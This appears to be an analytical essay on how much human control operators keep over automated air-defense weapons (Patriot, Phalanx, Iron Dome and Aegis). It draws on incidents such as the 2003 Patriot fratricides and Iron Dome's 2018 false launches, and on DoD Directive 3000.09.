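Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its users, reports that a series of operational tests before 2003 also found the automated logic prone to misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the findings did not reach crew training or operating procedures. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested whether they could.

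### How far automatic mode is "all-or-none"

Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". Operators can let the computer conduct the engagement or take over themselves, but they have few "decision leverage points", places where they can influence the engagement logic while it is running.

According to the 1987 manual, operators in automatic mode can still relabel a track, put one target on hold or engage another by hand. They can activate a weapons hold over a block of airspace, so that the computer fires by itself everywhere except where friendly aircraft are refueling. They can also switch off the radar's transmissions, which destroys any of the battery's missiles in flight but loses every track.

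Most of these controls either need preparation before the attack or stop the computer from acting on a conclusion it has already reached. An operator can overrule a "hostile" label but can't tell the computer to give less weight to a missing IFF reply on a day when half the friendly aircraft have the wrong codes. Hawley's "mostly" is therefore fair for the classification of tracks but too strong for the decision to fire, which a well-prepared crew could restrict by area or by target.

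### The change in guidance from 1984 to 1991

According to Hawley, the Army's guidance when it fielded Patriot in January 1984 was that units should not use automatic mode. Some in the Army had wanted to make it the normal operating mode, but early studies, in which Hawley took part, supported the view that it was unsuitable against aircraft. The mode stayed in the system because the logic was available and a mostly automated defense might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

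In Hawley's account, the 1991 Gulf War changed this. Iraq was firing Scuds, a type of short-range ballistic missile, and the Army had begun upgrading Patriot in 1988 to engage such missiles. Hawley argues that these engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to take part in each step.

As an illustration using the earlier formula, if the radar detects a ballistic missile 70 km away, approaching at 1,500 m/s, and the interceptor must meet it at 15 km, the crew has about 12 seconds to decide. This assumes the same 10 seconds for tracking and the same interceptor speed. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of slides for an MIT course, estimated that an officer needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify a launch, check the predicted impact point and identify the target, so only an officer near the fast end of that range would finish in time. Bertuccelli put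 the whole flight of an Al Hussein, Iraq's longer-range Scud, at six or seven minutes, but a battery's own radar may detect the missile only during the last part of it.

Bertuccelli also asked why crews would leave the system in automatic when they knew its radar could show false targets, and suggested that missing a missile could be far worse than shooting down a friendly aircraft. A missed missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down an aircraft would kill fewer than ten. A death toll in the thousands is more plausible for a chemical or nuclear warhead than for a conventional one, but Patriot crews had reason to fear chemical attack.

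The 1987 manual complicates Hawley's chronology. Three years after Patriot entered service, and before it could engage ballistic missiles, the Army called automatic the "preferred" engagement mode because of the "anticipated intensity of future conflicts". It was planning for attacks by large numbers of aircraft, and Hawley's early work had advised against using automatic mode for those. The guidance may have changed between 1984 and 1987, and units may have stayed in semi-automatic anyway, since the manual left the choice of mode to their standing procedures. The manual is better evidence of official policy in 1987 than a recollection published thirty years later. It seems that the Army was already ambivalent about automatic mode, and that the Scuds added speed to its earlier worry about numbers as a reason to use it.

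Hawley's recollection of what followed is more persuasive. The Army took the war as proof that the system worked, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Patriot units came to value "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against this reliance on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The paper was an early version of the study he published with Mares and Giammanco in 2005.

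Official priorities had also shifted toward ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) describes them as "perhaps the most alarming air threat" in regional conflicts and says Patriot units are expected to deploy early wherever an enemy has them. Aircraft remained targets, so the same crews had to be ready both for missiles, which seemed to require automatic fire, and for aircraft, which called for caution.

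### Threat type and launcher status

By 2003 a battery could be in automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, which leave the least time to respond and have the most distinctive flight paths. The computer applies the mode according to how it classifies each track, so if it mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile, the aircraft falls under automatic fire even though the crew meant to decide about aircraft themselves. The classification can also affect the weapon. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, the PAC-2 missile, which the Army introduced for the 1991 war, has a fuze with two settings, and the software selects one to suit the missile's mission.

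The launchers have their own controls. According to the 1987 manual, the control station can command a launcher only after the launcher's crew turns a key from "local" to "remote". The crew then has one minute to get at least 90 meters away. After the first of the 2003 shootdowns, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby to allow a second look before any shot. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until a launcher returned to ready.

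| Engagement mode for this type of threat | Launchers | When a qualifying target appears |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | No launch; bringing the launchers to ready only prepares for one |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | No launch until an operator authorizes it |
| Automatic | Standby | No launch; bringing a launcher to ready lets the system fire |
| Automatic | Ready | The system fires unless someone halts it |

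An order to bring launchers to ready therefore only prepares a battery to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it causes the battery to fire if a target is waiting. On April 2, 2003, a battalion officer who meant only to prepare gave that order in response to a false ballistic missile track, and a battery shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

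Turning the key of an Aegis ship's Fire Inhibit Switch can release a shot in the same way, but in the demonstration at Dahlgren the person with the key was in the room when the crew activated Auto-Special. A Patriot battalion's director sits in a different shelter from the battery crews, and standby is a safeguard only if the director knows which mode the batteries are in.

### Later changes and the newer command system

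In 2004 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that Patriot move toward "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy". The Army then tested a fire coordination center at the battalion command post, modeled on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, to give the people deciding on engagements a better picture of the battle. According to Hawley, the Army was tacitly accepting that two people in a van could no longer do the job alone. The Army has also tried to improve combat identification, which DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, listed among the aims of the Patriot software it assessed in 2018. Better identification would make both modes safer, because operators in semi-automatic mode also rely on the computer's labels.

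The Army's newer Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) replaces Patriot's control station and connects radars and launchers through a network. Janes' *US Army wrapping up ‘successful’ IBCS limited user test* describes an August 2020 live-fire test with two Patriot radars, two smaller Sentinel radars and Patriot launchers. The Army launched a jet-powered target drone and a mock ballistic missile almost simultaneously, and one interceptor failed to launch as planned. In combat, a crew facing an aircraft and a ballistic missile at the same time might well want automatic fire against the missile and a human decision about the aircraft. An interception in such a test would show that the network can pass targets to launchers, but it could happen in either semi-automatic or automatic mode. Sharing launchers across a network could also put more people in the position of the battalion officer in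 2003, who gave orders about launchers whose mode someone else had set.

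## Phalanx and Iron Dome: automatic firing at short range

Phalanx carries out nearly all of an engagement on a single gun mount, whereas a Patriot engagement passes between a radar, a control station and several launchers, with people at more than one point. The Phalanx mount holds a six-barreled 20 mm gun, a search radar, a tracking radar and the computers that connect them. It needs little from the ship besides electricity, cooling water and the ship's heading. The U.S. Navy began looking for such a weapon after October 1967, when Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles that warships then had no good way of stopping. The Navy installed the first production guns in 1980.

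### From search to cease-fire

NavWeaps, a reference website on naval guns, has a detailed account of an engagement, written by someone who served on an American destroyer in the 1960s. The search radar detects an approaching object at about 10 nautical miles, and the computer starts a track and ranks it against any others. At about 5 miles, the tracking radar locks on if the computer still classifies the object as a threat. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles. The account dates from 2009 and its distances are round numbers, but they give an idea of how little time there is.

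| Distance from the ship | What Phalanx does | Time to impact at 300 m/s | Time to impact at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) | Starts a track and ranks it | 62 s | 26 s |
| 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) | Confirms the threat and locks on | 31 s | 13 s |
| 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) | Opens fire | 12 s | 5 s |

The gun then corrects its own aim, a process called closed-loop spotting. The tracking radar follows both the missile and the outgoing rounds. The computer measures how far the stream of rounds is passing from the target and turns the gun to reduce that distance. The Navy's rounds contain no explosive, so they have to hit the missile itself.

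According to NavWeaps, the third round out of the barrel is usually on target. If that is right, the computer must aim well even without the correction. At 4,500 rounds a minute, the third round leaves less than three hundredths of a second after the first, which has by then traveled only about 30 m, so the correction comes too late to affect it. The correction presumably helps with the rest of the burst, as the missile maneuvers or the ship rolls.

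The computer also determines when to stop firing. It counts a target as destroyed if the target vanishes from the radar, or if its speed and direction change abruptly as it breaks up. The gun then turns to the next threat or ceases fire. GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, a U.S. government fact sheet, lists kill assessment and cease-fire among Phalanx's automatic functions. The timing matters because a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 21 seconds at the higher rate of fire, and sailors needed 10 to 30 minutes to reload the earliest version.

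### Automatic and manual modes

*Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), a brochure from the gun's maker, General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, advertises "completely autonomous" operation from search to kill assessment, but this describes only one of the gun's modes. *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), the US Navy's self-study course on fire control radar, lists two primary modes in its passage *Close-In Weapon System Radar*. In automatic mode, the computer picks out the threat, engages it and judges whether it has been destroyed. In manual mode, the computer still searches, tracks and decides what is a threat, but then displays a "recommend fire" indication, and an operator fires the gun. Another Navy training text, *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, names the same two modes for use against aircraft and missiles.

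Phalanx's manual mode is in effect semi-automatic, because the operator only accepts or ignores the computer's recommendation. That puts it at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. When Captain Galluch's sailors fired manually at Dahlgren, they worked out the firing solution themselves. An analyst who compared the two ships' settings by name would greatly overestimate how much of the work the Phalanx crew does.

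In automatic mode, the operator can still disengage a target with a "manual override", the closest thing to a hold-fire control that the Navy course describes. The operator works it from a panel in the combat information center or a second panel near the gun. An operator who waits until the gun opens fire on a 300 m/s missile has at most 12 seconds to recognize a mistake and use the override. If the target were an aircraft on a similar path, an override during most of that time would be too late to save it.

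A Phalanx that is on but in standby will not engage, as happened aboard the U.S. frigate *Stark* in 1987. The sequence NavWeaps describes begins with the weapon in automatic mode and loaded, with ammunition fed to the gun.

On ships without Aegis, the Navy can connect Phalanx to the Ship Self-Defense System, which coordinates guns, missiles and decoys. This system can recommend when to use each weapon or, in automatic mode, fire them itself. A crew may therefore have to keep track of two modes, the gun's and the coordinating system's. The Navy course does not specify which prevails if they differ.

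### Three tests of motion

Before it engages, Phalanx's computer applies three tests to a track, according to NavWeaps:

- Is the object getting closer to the ship? The computer discards anything moving away.
- Could it hit the ship, given its heading and speed?
- Is its speed between a minimum and a maximum? The operator can adjust both limits.

None of these tests checks whether the object is friendly. Phalanx does not recognize IFF replies, so it treats a friendly jet the same whether or not its transponder is working. A jet returning low and fast toward its own ship could pass all three tests. Manual mode adds a person who may know where the friendly aircraft are, but that person can be wrong, as when the crew of the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American aircraft in 1996.

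A Phalanx operator can protect friendly traffic mainly through the speed limits. Lowering the speed threshold to catch slow drones therefore puts a friendly helicopter at risk whenever it comes in to land. An Aegis crew that lowers its threshold for the same reason can still rely on an altitude condition to spare friendly aircraft.

The problem has probably grown as the Navy has used the gun against more types of target. The Navy developed Phalanx against antiship missiles, which are fast and fly straight at a ship. Later versions gained infrared sensors to find small boats and slow or hovering aircraft, and the 2024 brochure also lists surface mines as targets. A drifting mine is too slow to pass any sensible speed test, so the gun must use different criteria for such targets or leave more of the choice to an operator.

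Phalanx cannot identify its targets, but it is still a reasonable last resort. By the time something is 5 miles away and heading for the ship, other sensors and people have had a chance to identify it, and few friendly pilots have a reason to fly that path without warning. The Ship Self-Defense System, for example, combines IFF replies with radar tracks before it assigns a weapon. But Phalanx can also work alone, and then its safety depends on the crew keeping friendly aircraft out of the way or changing the mode in time. Because it judges targets by their motion, it can also fire at objects that are not aircraft. In 1991, the Phalanx on the U.S. frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse radar.

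### The *Gravely*'s last six seconds

On January 30, 2024, the U.S. destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile in the Red Sea. A senior defense official confirmed that the missile had come within a nautical mile of the ship, according to Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 km/h, at which a missile covers a nautical mile in about six seconds.

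American destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, according to officials quoted in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. A missile at that distance is more than 40 seconds away, which would leave time for a second attempt. The *Gravely* had only one Phalanx and no further defense if it missed. The reported distance of the *Gravely*'s intercept is also consistent with the gun's range. NavWeaps gives a maximum effective range of about 1,500 m for one of its standard rounds, and a missile at this speed covers that distance in five seconds.

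If the *Gravely*'s gun had been in manual mode and the "recommend fire" indication had appeared at 2 nautical miles, the missile would have reached the one-mile mark about six seconds later. A sailor who took three seconds to react would have used half the time available for firing and correcting. A quick operator who was expecting the attack could have fired in time, but would have had no time to investigate the track.

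Nobody has published which mode the gun was in. The official would not explain to Navy Times why the ship used Phalanx rather than one of its longer-range missiles. Lendon calls Phalanx "automated" in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, but the word describes the weapon, not its setting that night. The interception is good evidence of how little time the last layer of defense has, but does not establish that the computer fired on its own.

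### Phalanx on land

In the summer of 2005, the U.S. Army sent a version of Phalanx, which it calls C-RAM, to Iraq to protect bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It consists of a Phalanx mount on a trailer with a generator and a control station. Its rounds destroy themselves in flight if they miss, so that live ammunition doesn't fall on the people the system protects. By 2008 more than 30 were in use, and a spokesman for the manufacturer, Raytheon, credited them with defeating 105 attacks.

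At sea, Phalanx only has to determine whether an object will hit its own ship. On land it defends a whole base, where a mortar round that misses the gun may still hit a dining hall. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes how the Army therefore connects the gun to separate sensors and a command system, which predict where a round is going, rank the threats, warn people on the base and cue the gun. The crew on land has more to do than a ship's crew, because it has to watch a picture of the whole base, pass on warnings, and keep friendly helicopters clear of a gun that cannot recognize them.

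The public descriptions are less clear about whether an operator must approve each burst. The Army delegates engagement authority to the lowest level, but that only determines which people may decide to fire. According to Defense Industry Daily, the gun can fire "either autonomously or under manual command".

### How Iron Dome chooses what to ignore

Iron Dome also predicts where each rocket will land, partly to avoid firing interceptors at most of them. According to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS, a battery has a radar, a battle management center and three or four launchers with up to 20 interceptors each. The interceptors cost roughly $40,000 to $50,000 apiece. With 60 to 80 of them ready to fire, a battery that shot at every rocket would soon run out.

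The prediction is possible because an unguided rocket behaves much like a thrown stone once its motor burns out. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket that leaves the ground at speed *v* and angle *θ* travels a distance of

*v*² sin(2*θ*)/*g*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 300 m/s and 45 degrees, it flies for 43 seconds and lands 9.2 km away. If the radar overestimates the speed by 1 percent, the predicted impact point moves by about 180 m, which might be the difference between a field and a street. A real system has to allow for air resistance and wind as well, but it can keep correcting the prediction while the rocket is in the air. Drones and guided missiles don't follow such a path, so the method works less well for them.

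The computer marks a rocket as a threat if its predicted path ends in a protected area. It then compares possible interceptions, each a combination of interceptor, launcher and meeting point. Natan Barak, head of mPrest, which wrote the control software, put the number of combinations at 820 per threat in a 2012 talk reported by the Israeli science site Hayadan. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* gives a similar figure and lists the constraints: the interception should happen outside the protected area, respect no-fire zones, limit damage on the ground and avoid friendly aircraft. According to Globes' *Iron Dome developer*, a November 2012 interview with Barak, the computer takes about a second on average to pick the best option and gives priority to high-altitude interceptions above open ground.

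Barak added that the system gives up an interception that might endanger an aircraft. If interceptors are running short, it may fire one at a target instead of two, or none.

The computer then displays its recommended plan and, according to Defense Update, prompts the operator to authorize the launch. The operator can approve the plan, choose another suggested plan, or override the system and specify a launcher.

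Iron Dome does not engage rockets heading for open ground. In the summer of 2014, armed groups in Gaza launched about 4,500 rockets and mortar rounds at Israel. Israel identified around 800 as threats to populated areas and shot down 735, according to CSIS. More than four in five therefore drew no interceptor. Some of these fell out of reach of the nine batteries Israel had at the time. For most of the others, the computer in effect made the decision not to engage, without input from an operator. Rafael, which developed Iron Dome, calls this "selective defense" in a press release that Aviation & Defence Universe published as *Iron Dome's current capabilities are light years beyond its original design* (2021).

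This decision not to fire can cost lives if the prediction is wrong or the map is out of date, though people usually worry about a machine's decision to fire. In Israel Today's *Everything You Wanted Know About Israel's Iron Dome*, an operator named Elisha gave the example of a child playing on a patch of sand outside a city, whom the radar would not detect. Operators can see each predicted impact point on their display, so in principle they can overrule the computer and shoot. But with hundreds of rockets on the screen, they are unlikely to examine each one that the computer has not selected for interception.

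Soldiers also choose not to intercept some threats. In The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control*, from early 2024, a lieutenant responsible for the Haifa region described deciding in each case whether to shoot something down or leave it. A rocket may therefore go unanswered because the computer never flagged it or because an officer decided not to fire.

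### Does an operator approve each shot?

Public accounts differ on how the decision to fire is made. In the law review article *The Irony of the Iron Dome*, Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016) treat as settled that such systems are autonomous, because they can identify, track and engage targets "without human interference". They cite no source for that sentence. They mainly argue that the law of war should encourage systems like Iron Dome because such systems save civilians, and that any rules on autonomous weapons should exempt them.

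An earlier Israeli account lies somewhere in between. Colonel Zion Shai, a former air defense commander, wrote *The Active Defense Battle: The Commander's Challenges* for an Israeli military journal while Iron Dome was in development. He warned readers not to think of the human as marginal just because the technology was so advanced. But he described a soldier who has to understand the system and be able to intervene in its decisions, which sounds more like supervising a machine than authorizing each shot.

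| Account | Who is speaking | When | The human's part in firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai | Former air defense commander | Before Israel fielded the system in 2011 | Can intervene in the system's decisions |
| Globes and Hayadan | Head of the software developer | 2012 | Not mentioned; the computer picks the best option |
| Defense Update | Trade publication | Undated | Approves the computer's plan, or picks another |
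| Richemond-Barak and Feinberg | Two academics | 2016 | None needed |
| Israel Today | Operator | 2019 or later | Always makes the final decision and pushes the firing switch |
| Aviation & Defence Universe | Rafael, the main developer | 2021, about the first interception in 2011 | Crew decided to launch |
| The Jerusalem Post | Officer in charge of a shift | 2024 | Approves the interceptor, or lets the threat go |

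The Israeli soldiers and Rafael are the more reliable sources, and they agree that a person decides to launch. They have some reason to stress human judgment, since it reflects well on the soldiers and makes the weapon less controversial. Still, their accounts span more than a decade and are consistent with the trade publication's description of a request for permission. Barak's account doesn't contradict them, because a computer can pick the best plan and then wait for approval.

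Richemond-Barak and Feinberg may also be right if "can" means only that the system is technically able to fire by itself. Iron Dome could have an automatic mode that Israeli crews seldom or never use, although none of these accounts names one. Most likely, crews normally use Iron Dome in a semi-automatic mode, and outsiders don't know what other settings it has.

An operator's approval means more when there is time to consider the decision. The Haifa lieutenant sometimes had only three to five seconds to weigh everything and fire. *The Faces Behind the Success of the Iron Dome*, a page by the Israeli military, describes another officer's "7-second decision". When a slower target, an enemy drone, came over to collect intelligence, the lieutenant had time to call a higher official and get permission before shooting it down.

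Individual approval is hardest during large barrages. On October 7, 2023, an officer in charge of a battery near Gaza faced a four-hour attack in which Hamas fired around 3,000 rockets, or about one every five seconds across the whole front. In 2021, militants launched as many as 130 rockets in a single attack, according to Joanna van der Merwe of CEPA, another Washington think tank. If just over a third of those were heading for populated areas, as in that year's fighting overall, the batteries in range would have needed nearly 50 approvals almost at once.

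A shift in the Iron Dome control trailer usually has five soldiers, including a commander and a technician, according to Ynetnews' *'Failures happen, you can't stop'*. They could probably press the button for each launch, but they could not have examined the computer's reasoning each time. "Passive supervision", a phrase Bode and Watts apply to air defense generally, would be a fair description of their role even if every launch needed a human action.

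The computer is still taking on more of the work. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Iron Dome Receives Additional Upgrade* (June 2026) reports tests of changes that help the system deal with heavier fire. The ministry has also brought a laser weapon, Iron Beam, under the same battle management center. Crews will have to choose between two very different weapons in the same few seconds, which gives them more reason to accept whatever the computer recommends.

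### The launches of March 2018

Late on March 25, 2018, Iron Dome batteries near Gaza fired a salvo of interceptors although nobody had launched a rocket at Israel. The Israeli military confirmed the next day that the radar had picked up machine-gun fire, apparently from a Hamas exercise. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, the head of Israel's air defenses, blamed "over-sensitivity" (Ahronheim, 2018, *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*). The military had made the system more sensitive because it expected unrest along the border in the coming weeks.

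Ahronheim reported that 10 interceptors were fired, while Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, reported about 20. General Haimovich was defending a subordinate unit on the basis of a preliminary inquiry, but had little reason to invent an explanation that embarrassed the military. A similar incident had occurred in November 2015, when a battery at Ashkelon fired one interceptor at gunfire after upgrades had made the system highly sensitive, according to Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015).

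A sensitivity setting is the threshold for how closely an object must resemble a rocket before the system treats it as one. With a lower threshold, the system detects more real rockets but also mistakes more other objects for rockets. Suppose that in a quiet week the radar picks up one real rocket and 1,000 other objects, such as bullets, that look a little like rockets. The two settings would then compare as follows, using invented detection rates.

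| Threshold | Chance of detecting the rocket | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (flags 90% of rockets and 0.1% of other objects) | 90% | 1 |
| Sensitive (flags 99% of rockets and 1% of other objects) | 99% | 10 |

The operating mode is the same in both rows. With the sensitive setting, about ten of every eleven alarms are false because real rockets are so rare that week. During a war, with hundreds of rockets in the air, ten false alarms would be few by comparison, but each wasted interceptor would matter more. General Haimovich seems to have reasoned this way when he explained, in Zitun's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*, that in routine times the force would intercept things it would leave alone in an emergency.

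The battery commander was in the loop that night and chose to intercept. Haimovich said there were five seconds to decide, and praised the decision. In the simplified calculation above, a rocket fired at 45 degrees from 5 km away, the range Haimovich gave, would be in the air for about 32 seconds. Most of that time goes to detection, tracking and the interceptor's flight. The commander had to judge a track that, in Haimovich's words, "acted like a ballistic missile in every way", and apparently had no other information to check it against. Requiring approval did not prevent the mistake because the commander relied on the same radar as the computer, set to the same sensitivity.

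Haimovich insisted that there had been "neither a human nor technical error". His claim is defensible if the choice was between using a $50,000 interceptor and risking a rocket landing on a town. Even if the chance of a real rocket was only 1 percent, firing would be worthwhile if a hit would do more than $5 million of harm. The same tolerance for false alarms would be much harder to defend for a Patriot battery, because its false target may be a crewed aircraft.

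The false launches also set off sirens that sent thousands of people to shelters shortly before midnight, and Gross pointed out that repeated false alarms may teach residents to ignore real ones. Israeli tanks then shelled two Hamas positions in Gaza. Gross suggested that the army may have done so because it still believed that someone had fired at Israel.

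## Who may change the mode

When Iron Dome fired at machine-gun bullets in March 2018, a battery commander approved the launches, but the military had already made the radar more sensitive. In an automated engagement, different people can hold the power to write the rules the machine follows, activate a mode, authorize a shot, and stop it. A claim that "a human is in control" could refer to any of these four powers.

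| System | Writing the rules | Activating a mode | Authorizing a shot | Stopping a shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Ship's officers and senior sailors draft doctrine statements; the captain approves them | The captain, or the tactical action officer with a written order | The captain; against ballistic missiles, sometimes a much higher authority | The watch team, with the key before launch or an abort command after it |
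| Patriot | The designers; crews can adjust some settings | Console operators, under their unit's procedures | The Air Force, from 2003 until at least 2017 | Console operators |
| Phalanx | The designers; the operator can adjust the speed limits | An operator; whose permission this needs is not stated | An operator | An operator, with the manual override |
| Iron Dome | The developers; the military sets the sensitivity | Not stated | The officer in charge of the shift | Not stated |

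The column on authorizing a shot covers only modes that need authorization, because in automatic mode nobody approves individual shots. "Not stated" means that the accounts of Phalanx and Iron Dome discussed earlier don't identify anyone. Official manuals, public or not, may do so.

People can write rules and choose modes before an attack, when they may have time to consult each other, but they have only seconds to authorize or stop a shot. Whoever activates an automatic mode in effect authorizes every later shot that fits the rules. That person's seniority therefore matters more than the seniority of whoever is at the console when the missile arrives.

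### Predelegation on an Aegis ship

Only the captain of an Aegis ship can approve and activate its doctrine statements. According to Scharre, however, the captain can authorize the tactical action officer to activate them, but only through a written order that is part of the ship's official orders. This is predelegation, which means authorizing a subordinate or a machine in advance to fire under stated conditions. Activating an Auto-Special statement is also predelegation, because it authorizes the computer to fire. A ship can have both at once, with the captain authorizing an officer to authorize the computer.

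The written order matters most when the captain is out of the room. If several missiles appear while the captain is asleep, an officer who needs a minute to wake the captain and explain the situation could lose the ship, because a missile at 700 m/s covers 42 km in that time. With a written order, the officer can activate the saturation package at once, and there is a record of who accepted the risk. Scharre does not say how often captains issue such orders or what conditions they attach. The rule makes the captain responsible, but a more junior officer may often make the choice.

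Captain Galluch told Scharre that a crew should always make "a conscious decision to fire a weapon". In Auto-Special, the captain makes that decision for a kind of target, before any particular target appears.

Commanders above the ship may keep some decisions for themselves. In *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control*, Vice Admiral Williams (2011) describes a gap in the rules that became obvious in July 2009, when North Korea launched seven ballistic missiles over one weekend. The United States had a clear policy on who could release interceptors against a missile heading for its own territory, but none for tactical missiles aimed at other countries.

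Under the guidance that followed, a ship's captain may hold engagement authority because the window for a shot can be "mere seconds", but that authority may stay at the highest level for strategic reasons. The guidance also promotes "command by negation", in which a subordinate acts unless a superior objects. A senior officer then oversees a captain in roughly the same way that an operator oversees a computer in automatic mode.

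### Patriot: the designers' rules and the Air Force's permission

Patriot crews in 2003 chose among modes whose rules the designers had written. They also worked under the operational control of the Air Force, which at first let them fire in self-defense. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, the Air Force withdrew their engagement authority, even for self-defense. A battery could then fire only when the controlling Air Force authority specifically approved the shot. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

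This decision changed who could authorize a shot, but not the engagement logic or the system's settings. A battery in automatic mode with its launchers ready could still have fired without permission, so crews had to configure the system to match the new order.

The restriction also left little time to defend against ballistic missiles. In the earlier example, a crew had about 12 seconds to decide how to respond to one, and any request to the Air Force would have had to be made and answered in that time. Hawley thinks the order in essence took Patriot "out of the fight". Patriot batteries fired no more missiles in that campaign, but they also had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so the campaign didn't show how much the restriction weakened the defense.

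### Whose intent the automation carries out

Scharre sees different philosophies behind these arrangements. In his view, Aegis automation captures the intent of the ship's captain by recording decisions in advance. Patriot's automation largely replaces the operators' decisions with the intent of its designers and testers, which the operators may not fully understand.

If both crews learn that friendly drones will be returning at low altitude without working transponders, the Aegis crew can rewrite or deactivate the statement that would match the drones. The Patriot crew could not rewrite the scoring, so it would have to close a block of airspace to automatic fire or deal with the tracks one by one.

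The people who make the decisions also differ in experience. Galluch had 18 years of experience when he took command of a ship, while a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training made the decision in the first Patriot shootdown.

Hawley, whom Scharre interviewed, attributes part of the difference to how the two services prepare their crews. Aegis crews use their system every day at sea and get regular feedback on their performance. Patriot crews, even when deployed, mostly watch their screens, and Hawley says they train in a "sham environment" that is much easier than combat. The Army judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they keep ready, which gives them a reason not to make the training harder. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army also staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and trained them less.

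The contrast fairly describes where authority lies, but it is somewhat too favorable to Aegis. It compares a captain who went on to run the Aegis school with a lieutenant at a console, and Aegis ships have young sailors at consoles too. The more important difference is probably that those sailors cannot activate doctrine on their own. The authorship of the rules is also less one-sided than Scharre suggests. Under Patriot's 1987 manual, crews could choose among three sets of identification scores, and an Aegis captain's doctrine statements run on software that other people wrote.

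Seniority does not guarantee a good decision. The captain of the *Vincennes* personally ordered the shot that destroyed an airliner. Scharre wrote in 2018 that no Aegis ship had been involved in a similar accident in nearly thirty years, but the *Gettysburg* has since shot down a friendly fighter. When each Aegis crew writes its own rules, it also has only the months around a deployment to test them, whereas designers can spend years testing a single set.

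### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each shot.

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of aircraft does not. A captain who activates Auto-Special against cruise missiles has chosen a type of target, and the computer selects the individual missiles. Aegis is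 then working autonomously under the directive's definition, even if the captain wrote the statement carefully.

A new autonomous weapon, even one that also has semi-autonomous modes, normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. But the directive exempts most of the uses discussed here. An operator-supervised weapon does not need the senior review if it engages "materiel targets" in local defense of staffed installations, or of ships and other platforms with people on board, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The automatic modes of Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx all seem to fit this description, though such weapons still need testing, a legal review and approval through ordinary procurement channels.

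Two parts of the exemption are hard to apply. The directive does not explain how "materiel", which means equipment, applies to an aircraft with a pilot inside. It also requires an operator-supervised weapon to be designed so that operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A Phalanx operator can stop the gun, but one who notices a mistake only when it opens fire may already be too late to save a friendly aircraft.

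The exemption has grown since the Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012. The 2012 version covered the static defense of manned installations and the onboard defense of manned platforms, and it ruled out selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version adds networked defense, in which the weapon may be away from the place it protects, and a separate exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

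The directive covers mode changes in less detail. It requires a weapon's interface to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Such a display could have helped the battalion officer who lost track of the batteries' mode in 2003. The directive does not specify what rank a person needs to activate an automatic mode, and leaves such matters to the services' training and procedures.

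It also provides for extra testing of each new or revised "operating state" after a weapon enters service, if the Pentagon's test office asks for it. It does not address whether a new Aegis doctrine statement creates such a state. If it does, captains might need outside testers before every deployment. Otherwise, captains can create automatic behavior that nobody outside the ship has examined.

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest version in March 2026. On June 5, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gives early September as the deadline. The deadline seems to have passed without a new text becoming public, so the 2023 version is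 presumably still in force.

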